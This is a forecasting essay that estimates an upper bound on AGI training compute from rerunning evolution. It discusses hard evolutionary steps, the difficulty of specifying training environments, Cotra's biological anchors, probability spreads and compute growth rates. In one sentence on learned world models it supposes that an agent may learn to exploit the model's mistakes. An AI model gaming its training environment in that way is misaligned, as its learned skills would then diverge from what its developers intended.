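Hard steps close to the emergence of humans matter much more. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that evolution had two especially hard transitions, to the genetic code and to symbolic language. In each, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. This is a conjecture supported by a mathematical model, and it doesn't show how improbable either transition was. If they are right about language, AI developers have an advantage over evolution, because people have already invented language and written a great deal.

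### How large a correction to make

A forecaster can leave the 1e41 FLOP figure roughly unchanged if they accept the self-indication assumption, or if they agree with Mills and colleagues that intelligence tends to evolve once a planet's conditions allow it.

Anyone else has to ask which steps a rerun of evolution would repeat. Cotra's count begins with the first neurons, so the developer supplies a substitute for everything that evolved earlier and doesn't need to be lucky with it again. This removes most of the candidate steps. It also means that Erdil's factor of 100 no longer applies directly, because it depends on ten steps spread over the whole history of life, and probably only one or two of them happened in the 600 million years since neurons appeared.

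The same reasoning still gives a rough figure. If there were six equally hard steps with an overall chance of 1e-20, and only the last came after the first neurons, each would take, on average, about 700 times the Earth's habitable period. That is nearly 7,000 times as long as animals have existed, and multiplying 1e41 FLOP by this factor gives about 7e44. The factor is about 200 with ten steps and about 400,000 with four. Somebody who thinks the difficulty was spread fairly evenly could therefore defend adding two to six orders of magnitude, which would raise 1e41 FLOP to between 1e43 and 1e47, and 1e45 to between 1e47 and 1e51.

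No multiplier is defensible if one step was far harder than the others, or if Earth's first nervous systems arose by a lucky accident that most planets don't share. The calculation also needs an independent estimate of the overall chance. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one in 1e1000, even ten equally hard steps would require 1e100 times as long. In an infinite universe, intelligence would arise somewhere however unlikely it was, so our existence sets no lower limit on its probability. A forecaster who takes these possibilities seriously should give some probability to the bound failing altogether.

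## Why the right training environment cannot be specified in advance

A developer with enough computing power to simulate a world still has to decide which world to simulate. People who raise this problem often run together three different claims:

- Nobody knows which features of our evolutionary past led to general intelligence.
- Nobody has a test of general intelligence that is good enough to train a system against.
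- Nobody could list, even in principle, all the possibilities that a general intelligence has to deal with, so no programmer could build them into an environment.

Ignorance about the past makes shortcuts hard to find, but a full rerun of evolution would still be an option. If no program can capture the possibilities, however, even a full rerun on a computer would fail, and none of the estimates from 1e41 to 1e60 FLOP would be an upper bound.

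### Which features of our past mattered

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo framed the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Under the easy paths hypothesis, general intelligence would far outperform narrow skill in many environments, and ordinary training in those environments would produce generally intelligent systems. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and training in most others produces narrowly skilled systems.

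The "paths" are the routes training can take through a landscape in which each point is one setting of a model's parameters and the height is the model's error at that setting. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. An environment can fail to produce general intelligence because general intelligences lie hardly any lower than narrow systems, so training is only weakly driven towards them. It can also fail when they lie much lower but every downhill route from the start ends in another valley.

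Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. Researchers once expected that a program would need general intelligence to play chess well, and later tried Go and StarCraft, but each time they got a system that was good at the game and nothing else. The selection effect described in the last section weakens the apparent counterexample of human evolution, which produced intelligence even though nobody designed our ancestors' environment to do so.

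Ngo therefore looked for features of that environment that might be hard to recreate. They include large social groups, the calories in cooked meat, the need to coordinate while hunting, sexual selection, a long childhood with close parental ties, the benefits of teaching and of noticing when others break rules, dexterous fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses. If intelligence needed all of these in the right combination, designing a substitute environment would be difficult.

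Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, while its brain magically stays the same size and weight and uses no energy. The animal's body stays fixed, and only its brain evolves for a hundred million years or so. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should become generally intelligent. Ngo expects that most would acquire a few more skills suited to their way of life and never get as far as advanced mathematics. Some species are too solitary to gain much from communication, and others can't handle complex tools. Some might soon exploit other animals so well that more intelligence would be of little use.

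Nobody can run this experiment, so it shows what Ngo finds plausible rather than what would happen. Even if many species succeeded, the result would be hard to interpret, because animals share much of our evolutionary history. Sexual selection, for example, is ancient, but a simulated world would not include it unless somebody added it. The crows and octopuses discussed in the last section suggest that quite different ways of life can favour considerable cleverness, but we have only one example of a species going on to reach human-level intelligence.

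One commenter replied to Ngo that a lack of good environments was not holding researchers back. The commenter argued that nobody had failed to build a Go program because they lacked a good simulator, and that there were still many games no program could master. Ngo asked in response whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. Another commenter pointed out that developers can skip some of evolution's problems, such as getting language started. Ngo accepted this and agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. He still expected other features, such as flexible handling of objects, to be much harder to supply.

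A developer who doesn't know which of ten features of the environment mattered could include or leave out each one, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Trying every combination with a full run of 1e41 FLOP would take about 1e44 FLOP. Including all ten from the start would take less compute, as long as the unnecessary ones do no harm. This is only an illustration, because the real list is longer and most features come in degrees. But it suggests that not knowing what mattered mainly increases the compute needed, because the developer has to copy more of the world. That is a reason to use 1e45 FLOP instead of 1e41.

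### Training without a test of general intelligence

Training also requires a score that improves as the system becomes more capable. For language models the usual score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

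greghb did not object to perplexity as such. The problem was that nobody knew how low it had to go, or how much text it would take, before a model could use language for any purpose. In the exchange, Kokotajlo cited an essay that linked perplexity to other measures of ability. greghb pointed out that the evidence in it came from two small experiments, one with 8 data points and the other with 24. Both compared perplexity with people's impressions of whether the output seemed human, which is a vague standard and an easy one to game. greghb added that many language researchers thought the existing benchmarks were poor and had little to do with any task of real interest.

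Averaging the loss over all text can also hide improvement in the abilities that matter most. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a physics exercise, and a model learns enough physics to raise its probability for those answers from 1% to nearly 100%. The loss on each answer falls by 6.6 bits, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0000066 bits, which somebody watching the overall score would not notice. Training could still teach the physics, because the correction on those few tokens is large.

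The argument is weaker now than when greghb made it in 2021, because developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. Cao and Yang (2026) observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI has advanced fastest where checking is easy, formal and automatic, as in code and mathematics. They call the remaining difficulty the verifier gap. Part of it is delay, as in a drug trial, where results take time but everyone agrees on what would count as success. The harder part is judging a new concept whose usefulness will only become clear later.

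Cao and Yang give a test for whether a concept is worth keeping. Adding it should shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition:

L(concept) + Σ L_with(f) < Σ L_without(f),

where the sums run over the tasks f, and each term is the length of the shortest solution that a search with a fixed budget can find. The concept should also bring at least one task within reach that the search could not solve before. A program called DreamCoder already does something similar in a narrow setting. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of its solutions into reusable functions, and uses these to solve further tasks. But somebody has to supply the family of tasks. Much of the value of "entropy" or "gene" came from questions that nobody could have asked before the concept existed, so no list of tasks drawn up beforehand would have shown it.

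A good score can also mislead. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that one can't infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. If you cut two opposite corners off a checkerboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A program could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person could instead notice that every domino covers one red and one black square, but 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain, and know the answer immediately for a board of any size. Both methods give the correct answer, but only the second is general. Tests on larger boards would distinguish the two methods, so this is as much an argument for better tests as against testing. AI systems have now proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Roitblat's claim that current models could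 not solve problems of insight with no known answer is out of date.

Natural selection had no test of general intelligence either. It favored animals only by how many of their offspring survived. A developer who reruns evolution could select on the same basis, so the lack of a test matters only to developers who want to reach general intelligence faster than a rerun would.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study evolutionary algorithms, argue that a direct test would often make the search worse, because the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal. For example, engineers working on radio developed the vacuum tubes that the first electronic computers used. Anybody who had judged early tubes by their ability to calculate would have rejected them.

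In one experiment by Lehman and Stanley, simulated robots had to find their way through a maze. When the researchers selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, the population got stuck in dead ends near it, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When they ignored the exit and selected robots that finished somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. This worked because the maze was closed. When they opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places by wandering into empty space, and both methods nearly always failed. A search for novelty doesn't need a test of the final goal, but it still needs an environment in which new behaviour tends to lead to progress.

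### Possibilities that nobody can list

The most radical claim comes from theoretical biology. Before physicists calculate how a system will change, they write down its phase space, the set of all states it could be in. For a planet, this is every combination of position and momentum. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue that we cannot write down a phase space for evolution, because the relevant possibilities keep changing in ways we cannot state in advance.

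Longo and colleagues argue partly from the number of possible proteins. A protein 200 amino acids long could have any of 20^200 sequences, or about 1e260. If each of the 1e80 particles in the universe made a new protein in every Planck time (about 5e-44 seconds), they would make about 1e141 over the age of the universe. Longo and colleagues write that making all the sequences would take 1e39 times the age of the universe, but on these assumptions it would take about 1e119 times. With either figure, only a tiny fraction of the possible proteins can ever exist, and which ones do depends on history.

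This shows that the list is long, but a very short program could print every sequence given enough time. Longo and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a piece of glass also gets stuck in a small share of its possible arrangements, yet physicists can describe every possible arrangement within one fixed phase space.

Longo and colleagues argue mainly from biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping counts as its function because that is what keeps the animal alive. The properties that matter may change, as with feathers, which probably kept some dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. We can tell which properties of a part were useful only after selection has acted, and each new organism also creates opportunities for others. Longo and colleagues conclude that nobody can write down the relevant variables beforehand, so nobody can write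 the equations that govern them.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) applies this to AI. It starts from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. A screwdriver can tighten a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. No use follows logically from another, and Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could ever list every use.

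They argue that an algorithm needs such a list. A programmer has to define the objects, properties and operations that a program works with, and the program can only recombine them. They compare this to building with Lego. The bricks allow a vast number of combinations, but somebody with scissors and sticky tape can go beyond them. An organism can also go beyond a predefined set of elements because it maintains itself and therefore has needs of its own, which make some features of the world matter to it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also contrasts algorithms with organisms, which make themselves.

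Roli and colleagues don't think a body would help. They imagine a robot that must open a coconut using only an engine block. It might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to distinguish this progress from a step that makes none, such as moving the block to the left. If success requires several such discoveries in a row, the robot has no gradient to follow and must rely on luck.

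Roli and colleagues' most important claim for an upper bound based on evolution is that simulations of life always get stuck at some level of complexity and never produce anything beyond what their premises implicitly contained. In Avida, a well-known example, digital organisms compete for resources, reproduce and mutate, and some have evolved into parasites on others. Roli and colleagues still conclude that no algorithm can reproduce the open-ended character of natural evolution. If they are right, a developer can't fall back on rerunning evolution.

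### Why a program may not need the list

A programmer can specify the rules of a simulated world without listing everything agents will do in it. In 2019, OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The agents went through six successive strategies. Hiders built shelters out of boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Later, seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor, which the researchers had not expected the simulation to allow.

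Roli and colleagues anticipate such examples and reply that surprising behaviour still follows from a program's rules. This is true, but it makes their claim much weaker. Everything in a simulation follows from its rules, its inputs and any random numbers it draws. If the laws of physics are computable, everything organisms do also follows from rules and chance. According to *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any physical system whose defining equations are known. A sufficiently detailed simulation of an engine block and a coconut would therefore allow an agent to crack the coconut on the block, even if nobody had thought of it.

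Longo and colleagues add that some mutations result from random quantum events. A rerun would not need to reproduce those particular mutations, though, and could use random numbers to generate similar ones.

So the dispute is about whether life and thought are computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that nobody has found a natural process that goes beyond computation. Mathematicians have proved that some models of physics contain questions no program can answer, but the proofs rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in the real world. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands still think that life and cognition may not be entirely computable, and that researchers should examine the alternatives. *Will AI Succeed?* argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that cognition is not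 computable, and no such proof has won general acceptance. By contrast, everyone accepts the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

Rapaport (2024) wrote *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* in response to a different book, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, which argues that nobody can model the human brain accurately enough to build AGI. But his reply applies here too. He argues that an artificial system only has to perform within the range of human ability, which is far from perfect. Nobody knows all the uses of an engine block, so a machine doesn't need to know them all to qualify as AGI.

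Participants in a forum thread called *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* dispute another of Roli and colleagues' premises, that an algorithm's output depends entirely on its input, whereas an organism's behaviour also reflects the history of its internal organisation. One reply is that a trained network's parameters are such a history. This seems right for the premise as stated, although it doesn't show that a network has goals of its own. Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, hold that it makes sense to call something a computer to the extent that doing so helps an observer predict and control it better than other descriptions would. This avoids the question of what organisms really are. Their view gives a reason to try the simulation, but doesn't guarantee that it would work.

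A more mathematical version of the claim is no stronger. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, measure the information in a history by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. For a machine with fixed rules and a fixed starting state, that program is never much longer than a description of the machine plus the number of steps it has taken. So the machine can't keep adding new information of this kind. But Hegelich and colleagues treat physical systems as fixed in the same sense, so the result doesn't give organisms an advantage over computers. The limit also disappears if the machine receives truly random numbers or new data from outside. And a world with a short description can still be very complicated. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has pointed out that a short program could run every computable universe in turn.

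A narrower version of the objection holds up. A simulation contains only the possibilities that its physics allows. In a game made of blocks, nobody can crack a coconut on a lump of iron unless a programmer has written a rule for it. A coarse world therefore leaves out many of the accidents that evolution exploited, and a developer who wants to include them has to simulate the world in more detail.

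The record of artificial life is weaker evidence than Roli and colleagues suggest. A thousand processors running at 1e11 FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3e21 FLOP, nearly 20 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for nervous systems over the course of evolution. But more computing power doesn't help a simulation that has stopped producing anything new. Nobody has yet built one that clearly keeps producing new things, so forecasters have to assume that a rerun of evolution would do so, without a smaller example to support the assumption.

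### Letting an algorithm make the environments

If people don't know which environment to build, they could have an algorithm search for one. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes "AI-generating algorithms" with three parts. One searches for network designs, another learns how the networks should learn, and a third produces environments for them. Clune considers producing environments the hardest and least understood part. He argues that this general approach is the only one certain to work, because it has already worked once, in Darwinian evolution. That precedent applies to a designed algorithm only if the algorithm keeps whatever made evolution succeed, which Clune describes as an open question.

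Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, describe a process with two loops. The inner loop trains a model on the data or environments available. The outer loop looks for new ones, preferably just beyond what the model can do, since the model learns nothing from a task it has mastered and very little from one that is far too hard. They argue that a fixed simulator can't be enough on its own, however many settings it has, because it only offers the experiences it was built to produce.

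*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* also avoids the need for an absolute test of intelligence. It rejects overall scores like Legg and Hutter's as impossible to compute, and instead defines model A as more general than model B if A reaches an acceptable standard on more tasks and does at least as well as B on the other tasks where B reaches that standard. This only requires comparisons on tasks that somebody has set. The weakness of this definition is that many pairs of models can't be ranked. If A can only translate and B can only drive, for example, neither is more general.

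Several experiments have tested parts of this idea:

| System | How it gets its environments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| POET, Uber, 2019 | Alters obstacle courses for two-legged walkers, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard | Walkers mastered courses that defeated walkers trained directly on them |
| XLand, DeepMind, 2021 | Generates three-dimensional worlds and games, and adjusts the tasks as the agents improve | Each agent in the last generation had 200 billion steps of training on 3.4 million tasks, and could make progress on almost all new tasks of the same kind |
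| Dreamer 4, DeepMind, 2025 | Learns to predict Minecraft from recorded play, then trains an agent inside its own predictions | The agent sometimes found diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the real game |
| Genie 3, DeepMind, 2025 | Generates a world from a written description | Users could move around in it at 24 frames per second, and it stayed consistent for a few minutes |

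POET, Clune's own first step, had Stanley and Lehman among its co-authors and supports their view of stepping stones. A walker often learned a difficult course by first training on another that didn't look like preparation for it. XLand shows that a generator can produce far more variety than people could design by hand. But all 3.4 million tasks used the same simple objects and physics, and the agents' abilities were limited to that kind of world. XLand's results are evidence that broader training produces broader ability, within limits set by the generator.

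Dreamer 4 and Genie 3 are learned world models, networks that predict what will happen next in response to an action. They avoid much of the specification problem because nobody has to write down how water flows or doors open. They can also include uses of objects that appear in their training recordings but that no programmer thought of. However, a world model has to extrapolate to anything its recordings don't show, and an agent may learn to exploit its mistakes. The simulated worlds also stay consistent for a few minutes at most, which is much too short for learning skills whose consequences take months or years to appear.

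Using a generator still requires judgement about what to generate. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proves that a finite set of basic elements can produce an unlimited number of combinations, provided at least one of the rules for combining them can be applied to its own results. For example, repeatedly adding one, starting from zero, produces all the natural numbers. But it stresses that an unlimited number of combinations is not enough, because a badly chosen set of elements produces infinitely many just as easily. An algorithm could generate new mazes for ever without making anything that requires more than finding the way out. Selecting tasks of the right difficulty avoids wasted effort, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks lead to general intelligence.

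### Competition between agents

Karnofsky suggested a simpler environment in his reply to greghb. He thinks most of what is interesting and challenging about human life comes from competing with other people, so a developer might set up some form of natural selection in which AI systems compete with each other. He doesn't expect the result to depend much on details such as how our ancestors found food, but he does expect this approach to take a lot of computation.

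If he is right, much of Ngo's list becomes unnecessary. The developer would need to give the agents rivals, allies and something to compete for, but could leave out cooked meat. The environment would also become harder as the agents improved, as it did in hide-and-seek.

The examples so far suggest that competition makes agents better at the task they compete in but doesn't broaden that task. AlphaGo Zero learned only Go. Many social animals have competed with their own kind for millions of years without approaching human intelligence. To produce general intelligence, a contest has to keep rewarding it, perhaps by letting the players make tools, form alliances and teach each other. Designing such a contest might be much easier than recreating the Pleistocene environment, but nobody has shown which rules would be enough.

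### Using what people have already written

Language models let developers avoid most of this design work, because text already contains the results of human evolution and history. It describes uses of screwdrivers and engine blocks that no programmer would have listed, along with concepts such as entropy and the arguments for them. Karnofsky was optimistic partly for this reason. The internet covers many aspects of human life and keeps growing, and developers can also record experts at work or design products that collect data. He thought science and engineering were especially suitable because much of the work leaves a digital record.

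greghb granted that unlimited text might be enough in theory, but worried that the amount needed could be "more text than can fit on earth". Jiang and colleagues have two other objections. Any fixed collection of text is incomplete, and it goes out of date. They give the example of a virtual assistant that can't keep up with new products, events or turns of phrase unless it continues to gather data. These are good reasons to add other kinds of experience, but they don't show that a model trained mainly on text would fall short of general intelligence. After all, people also have to look up the news.

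Found data also reduces the problem of knowing which features of the environment mattered. A developer who uses text doesn't need to know whether teaching or cooking produced human intelligence, because people who were already intelligent wrote the text. But the developer gives up certainty, since evolution is known to be enough to produce intelligence, while text may not be.

### Which claims survive

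We still know little about which conditions in our evolutionary past produced general intelligence. A developer who wants to rerun evolution therefore has a reason to copy more of the world, and nobody can promise that a simpler substitute would work. Developers also still lack a test for original research and other work whose value takes a long time to appear, but this has become much less of an obstacle where programs can check the answers. Neither problem shows that the evolutionary bound is too low, provided the budget covers a sufficiently detailed world.

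A program might be able to produce every possibility even though nobody can list them all in advance. A forecaster who finds the biological argument partly convincing could assume that a rerun needs much more physical detail, and use 1e60 FLOP or more instead of 1e41. One who thinks that life might not be computable should give some probability to no amount of computation being enough.

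## Turning an upper bound into probabilities and dates

An upper bound doesn't show how much less experience would be enough, so a forecaster has to spread probability over the amounts below it and then estimate when developers will reach them. Cotra treats the bound as one hypothesis among several. A forecaster with less faith in the other hypotheses could instead treat every order of magnitude below the bound as equally likely. The arguments about worms, weather and atoms affect the forecast a great deal under this second method but hardly at all under Cotra's.

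### The bound as one hypothesis among several

Cotra weights each hypothesis by her probability that it is roughly right about the least computation needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median, FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 25% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 3e33 | 35% |
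| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 80% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 1e41 | 90% |
| More than any of these | 10% | None | 100% |

Some summaries of Cotra's report differ from it. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and Astral Codex Ten's retrospective gives Erdil's figure for the evolution anchor, 1e45 FLOP, instead of Cotra's.

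The three neural network hypotheses and the genome anchor share the formula introduced earlier:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

Cotra centres her estimate of F, the computation per second of experience, on 1e16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. She estimates P, the number of parameters, from two ranges. Ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter at each step, and she guesses that a model working at human speed takes 0.1 to 10 steps per second. She settles on one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second for an ordinary network, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

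In one worked example Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, and with those values a model of this size needs about 6.5e14 samples, or roughly two per parameter. If the horizon length H, the experience needed for useful feedback, is 32 seconds, the total is

1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP.

If it is a year, the total is 2e38. Cotra draws the inputs from wide distributions instead of using single values, and her medians are lower, at 1e31 and 1e38.

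Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones up to about 12 days, and her long ones up to 32 years. She takes long horizons seriously because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Natural selection may have produced that ability by acting on whole lifetimes, so it could take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

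Most tasks mix fast and slow feedback, and a small amount of slow feedback can account for most of the computation. If 1% of the samples take a year each and the rest take a second, the average horizon is nearly four days, almost all of it from the long samples. A model may not need to be good at the slow part, though. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five learned to beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra gives the medium horizon the most weight because she expects human feedback, shorter sub-tasks and similar shortcuts to shorten a horizon of months or years by two or three orders of magnitude.

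Cotra counts a hypothesis in this mixture as correct if any successful training run uses about as much computation as it predicts, so the evolution anchor can be correct even if nobody simulates evolution. A run of 1e41 FLOP could, for example, train a model that does a hundred times more computation per second than her central estimate. She gives a 10% probability that even 1e41 FLOP would be too little. She thinks somebody could defend 25%, but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50%. When she converts the requirements to dates, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century if 1e41 FLOP is too little.

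If a forecaster decides that rerunning evolution would take 1e60 FLOP, at most a tenth of the mixture's probability moves out of reach. The hypotheses with lower requirements still hold 80% of the probability, and the median stays within the medium horizon. Epoch AI lists Cotra's results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Without the evolution anchor, the 2100 figure would fall no lower than 68%, and the 2050 figure would change much less.

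Sempere, who objected that the evolution anchor leaves out the environment, therefore suggests only small updates towards later dates. Someone who tracks their timeline in a spreadsheet and doesn't care much about the anchor might update by 0.1%. Someone who relied heavily on Cotra's report, and now moves all of the anchor's weight to much later dates, might update by 10%. Sempere allows for a larger update by people who, like Sempere, cared about the evolutionary bound more than its weight in the report suggests.

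### Spreading probability evenly up to the bound

The alternative needs only a lower limit L, which is an amount that developers have already used without producing AGI, and the bound B. If every order of magnitude between them is equally likely to contain the true requirement, the probability that an amount X is enough is

P(X) = log₁₀(X/L) / log₁₀(B/L).

Take 1e27 FLOP as an illustrative lower limit. There are 14 orders of magnitude between it and 1e41, so the chance that four more are enough is 4/14, or 29%. The other two bounds, for a detailed living world and for chemistry everywhere, give lower chances:

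| Bound, FLOP | Orders of magnitude above 1e27 | Chance that 1e31 is enough | Median, FLOP | Chance and median if the bound has a 10% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e41 | 14 | 29% | 1e34 | 26%, 6e34 |
| 1e45 | 18 | 22% | 1e36 | 20%, 1e37 |
| 1e60 | 33 | 12% | 3e43 | 11%, 2e45 |

Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude is a substantial assumption. Spreading it evenly over the number of FLOP instead would put 90% of it in the last factor of ten below the bound, and the chance that 1e31 FLOP is enough would be one in ten billion. The logarithmic version makes more sense for a quantity whose scale is unknown, but it gives the range from 1e27 to 1e28 the same probability as the range from 1e40 to 1e41, although developers know far more about the lower range.

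The bound matters so much under the even spread because it sets the width of the range, and so affects the probability of every amount inside it. In Cotra's mixture, evidence about brains, horizons and existing networks fixes most of the probability independently of the bound. Suppose a biologist shows that a rerun of evolution would have to include the chemistry inside every cell, and a forecaster using the even spread raises the bound from 1e41 to 1e60 FLOP in response. The chance that 1e31 FLOP would be enough to train a neural network to the level of AGI then falls from 29% to 12%, even though the discovery has no obvious bearing on that question.

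A forecaster who spreads probability evenly up to a bound of 1e60 also makes a strong claim, since 19 of the 33 orders of magnitude lie above 1e41. The even spread gives a 58% probability that as much computation as all nervous systems have ever done would be too little, even for the best method people can find. That is more than Cotra thought anyone could defend. With a bound of 1e45 the figure is 22%, which is within the range she considered reasonable. Someone who takes the chemical argument seriously would do better to spread perhaps 90% of the probability up to 1e41 and put the rest above it. This gives the 26% and 6e34 in the first row of the table, which stay the same however far the upper tail extends.

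Reserving some probability for the bound being wrong also gives more sensible results if AGI fails to appear. Without that reserve, a bound of 1e41 FLOP implies a 7% chance of success in the next order of magnitude. If developers reached 1e37 FLOP without AGI, that chance would rise to 25%, and at 1e40 it would be 100%. Most people would by then have begun to doubt the bound. A forecaster who initially gave the bound a 10% chance of being wrong would raise that to 28% if developers reached 1e37 FLOP without AGI.

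### From orders of magnitude to years

If the computation in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to get from L to an amount X is

years = log₁₀(X/L) / log₁₀(g).

The result depends heavily on what one counts as growth. Astral Codex Ten reports figures from Epoch AI on which physical computation grows 3.6 times a year and better algorithms make it go 3.0 times further. Together they give growth of 10.7 times a year in effective compute. Starting again from 1e27 FLOP:

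| Amount, FLOP | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1e31, four more orders of magnitude | 7 | 4 |
| 1e34, median with a bound of 1e41 | 13 | 7 |
| 1e36, median with a bound of 1e45 | 16 | 9 |
| 1e41 | 25 | 14 |
| 3e43, median with a bound of 1e60 | 30 | 16 |
| 1e45 | 32 | 17 |
| 1e60 | 59 | 32 |

At the faster growth rate, someone who accepts a bound of 1e41 and spreads probability evenly would give AGI a 29% chance of arriving within about four years, provided that the necessary data and environments become available as quickly as the computing power. Raising the bound to 1e45 delays reaching it by only four to seven years, less than the gap between the dates implied by the two growth rates.

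Forecasters should use the slower rate for a literal rerun of evolution. The threefold gain from algorithms lets developers train a neural network to a given standard with a third of the computation they needed a year earlier, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations in a simulation of 1e21 worms. Programmers might find ways to simulate a worm with less computation, but there is no reason to expect those savings to come as quickly as improvements in language models. And if they saved computation by replacing natural selection with a better search, they would no longer be repeating the process that is known to have worked. The faster rate suits the amounts in between, where the forecaster is betting that some improved form of present methods will succeed.

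Mixing the units causes a different mistake. Cotra states her requirements in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while a count of operations in nervous systems measures physical computation, which doesn't depend on the year. If algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, one FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 730 in 2020, and a run of 5e26 FLOP is equivalent to nearly 4e29 in Cotra's units. Comparing 5e26 directly with her short-horizon median of 1e31 suggests that developers are short by a factor of 20,000, when the gap is closer to 30. The opposite error is to convert today's runs into 2020 units and also lower the requirement to account for better algorithms, which counts the same progress twice.

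The conversion also makes the two methods easier to compare. The 1e31 FLOP in the even-spread example assumes 2026 algorithms, so it corresponds to about 7e33 in Cotra's units. She puts 35% of her weight on hypotheses with medians below that figure, not far from the 29% that the even spread gives with a bound of 1e41.

### Growth rates in late 2026 and how long they can last

More recent figures are somewhat higher. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that pace, 14 orders of magnitude take 20 years. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. That estimate is rough because, as Epoch AI explains, it relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Starting from 5e26 instead of 1e27 adds about five months at fivefold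 growth, so the uncertainty about the starting point matters little.

The growth rate is a bigger problem, because several of the trends behind it will end. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth of five times a year would drop to about 3.6 times unless developers added chips faster.

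The leading companies have also grown faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at four times a year for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI. They can keep this up by outbidding other buyers, but once they use most of the world's supply, as Epoch AI points out, they can't grow much faster than that supply does. The industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending quadrupled every year, it would exceed the present output of the world economy in less than six years. At 2.5 times a year, the 14 orders of magnitude would take 35 years instead of 20 or 25.

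Developers also don't always use more computation for each new model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than it used for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks the total, including experiments, was probably higher.

For a literal rerun, physics is a more serious obstacle than money. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and can draw about 1.1 gigawatts. At roughly 1e15 FLOP/s per chip, it would need 4.5 trillion years to perform 1e41 FLOP, and would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 40,000 years. Chips will become more efficient, but even if each FLOP erased a single bit at Landauer's minimum for room temperature, 1e41 FLOP would use between two and three years of the world's current electricity output. At that minimum, 1e60 FLOP would use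 more than 200,000 years of the Sun's entire output.

The 25 and 59 years in the table are therefore products of arithmetic, not forecasts of when someone will rerun evolution. The times for the next few orders of magnitude are much more realistic, and they are the ones that matter to someone who expects AGI to need far less than the bound.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

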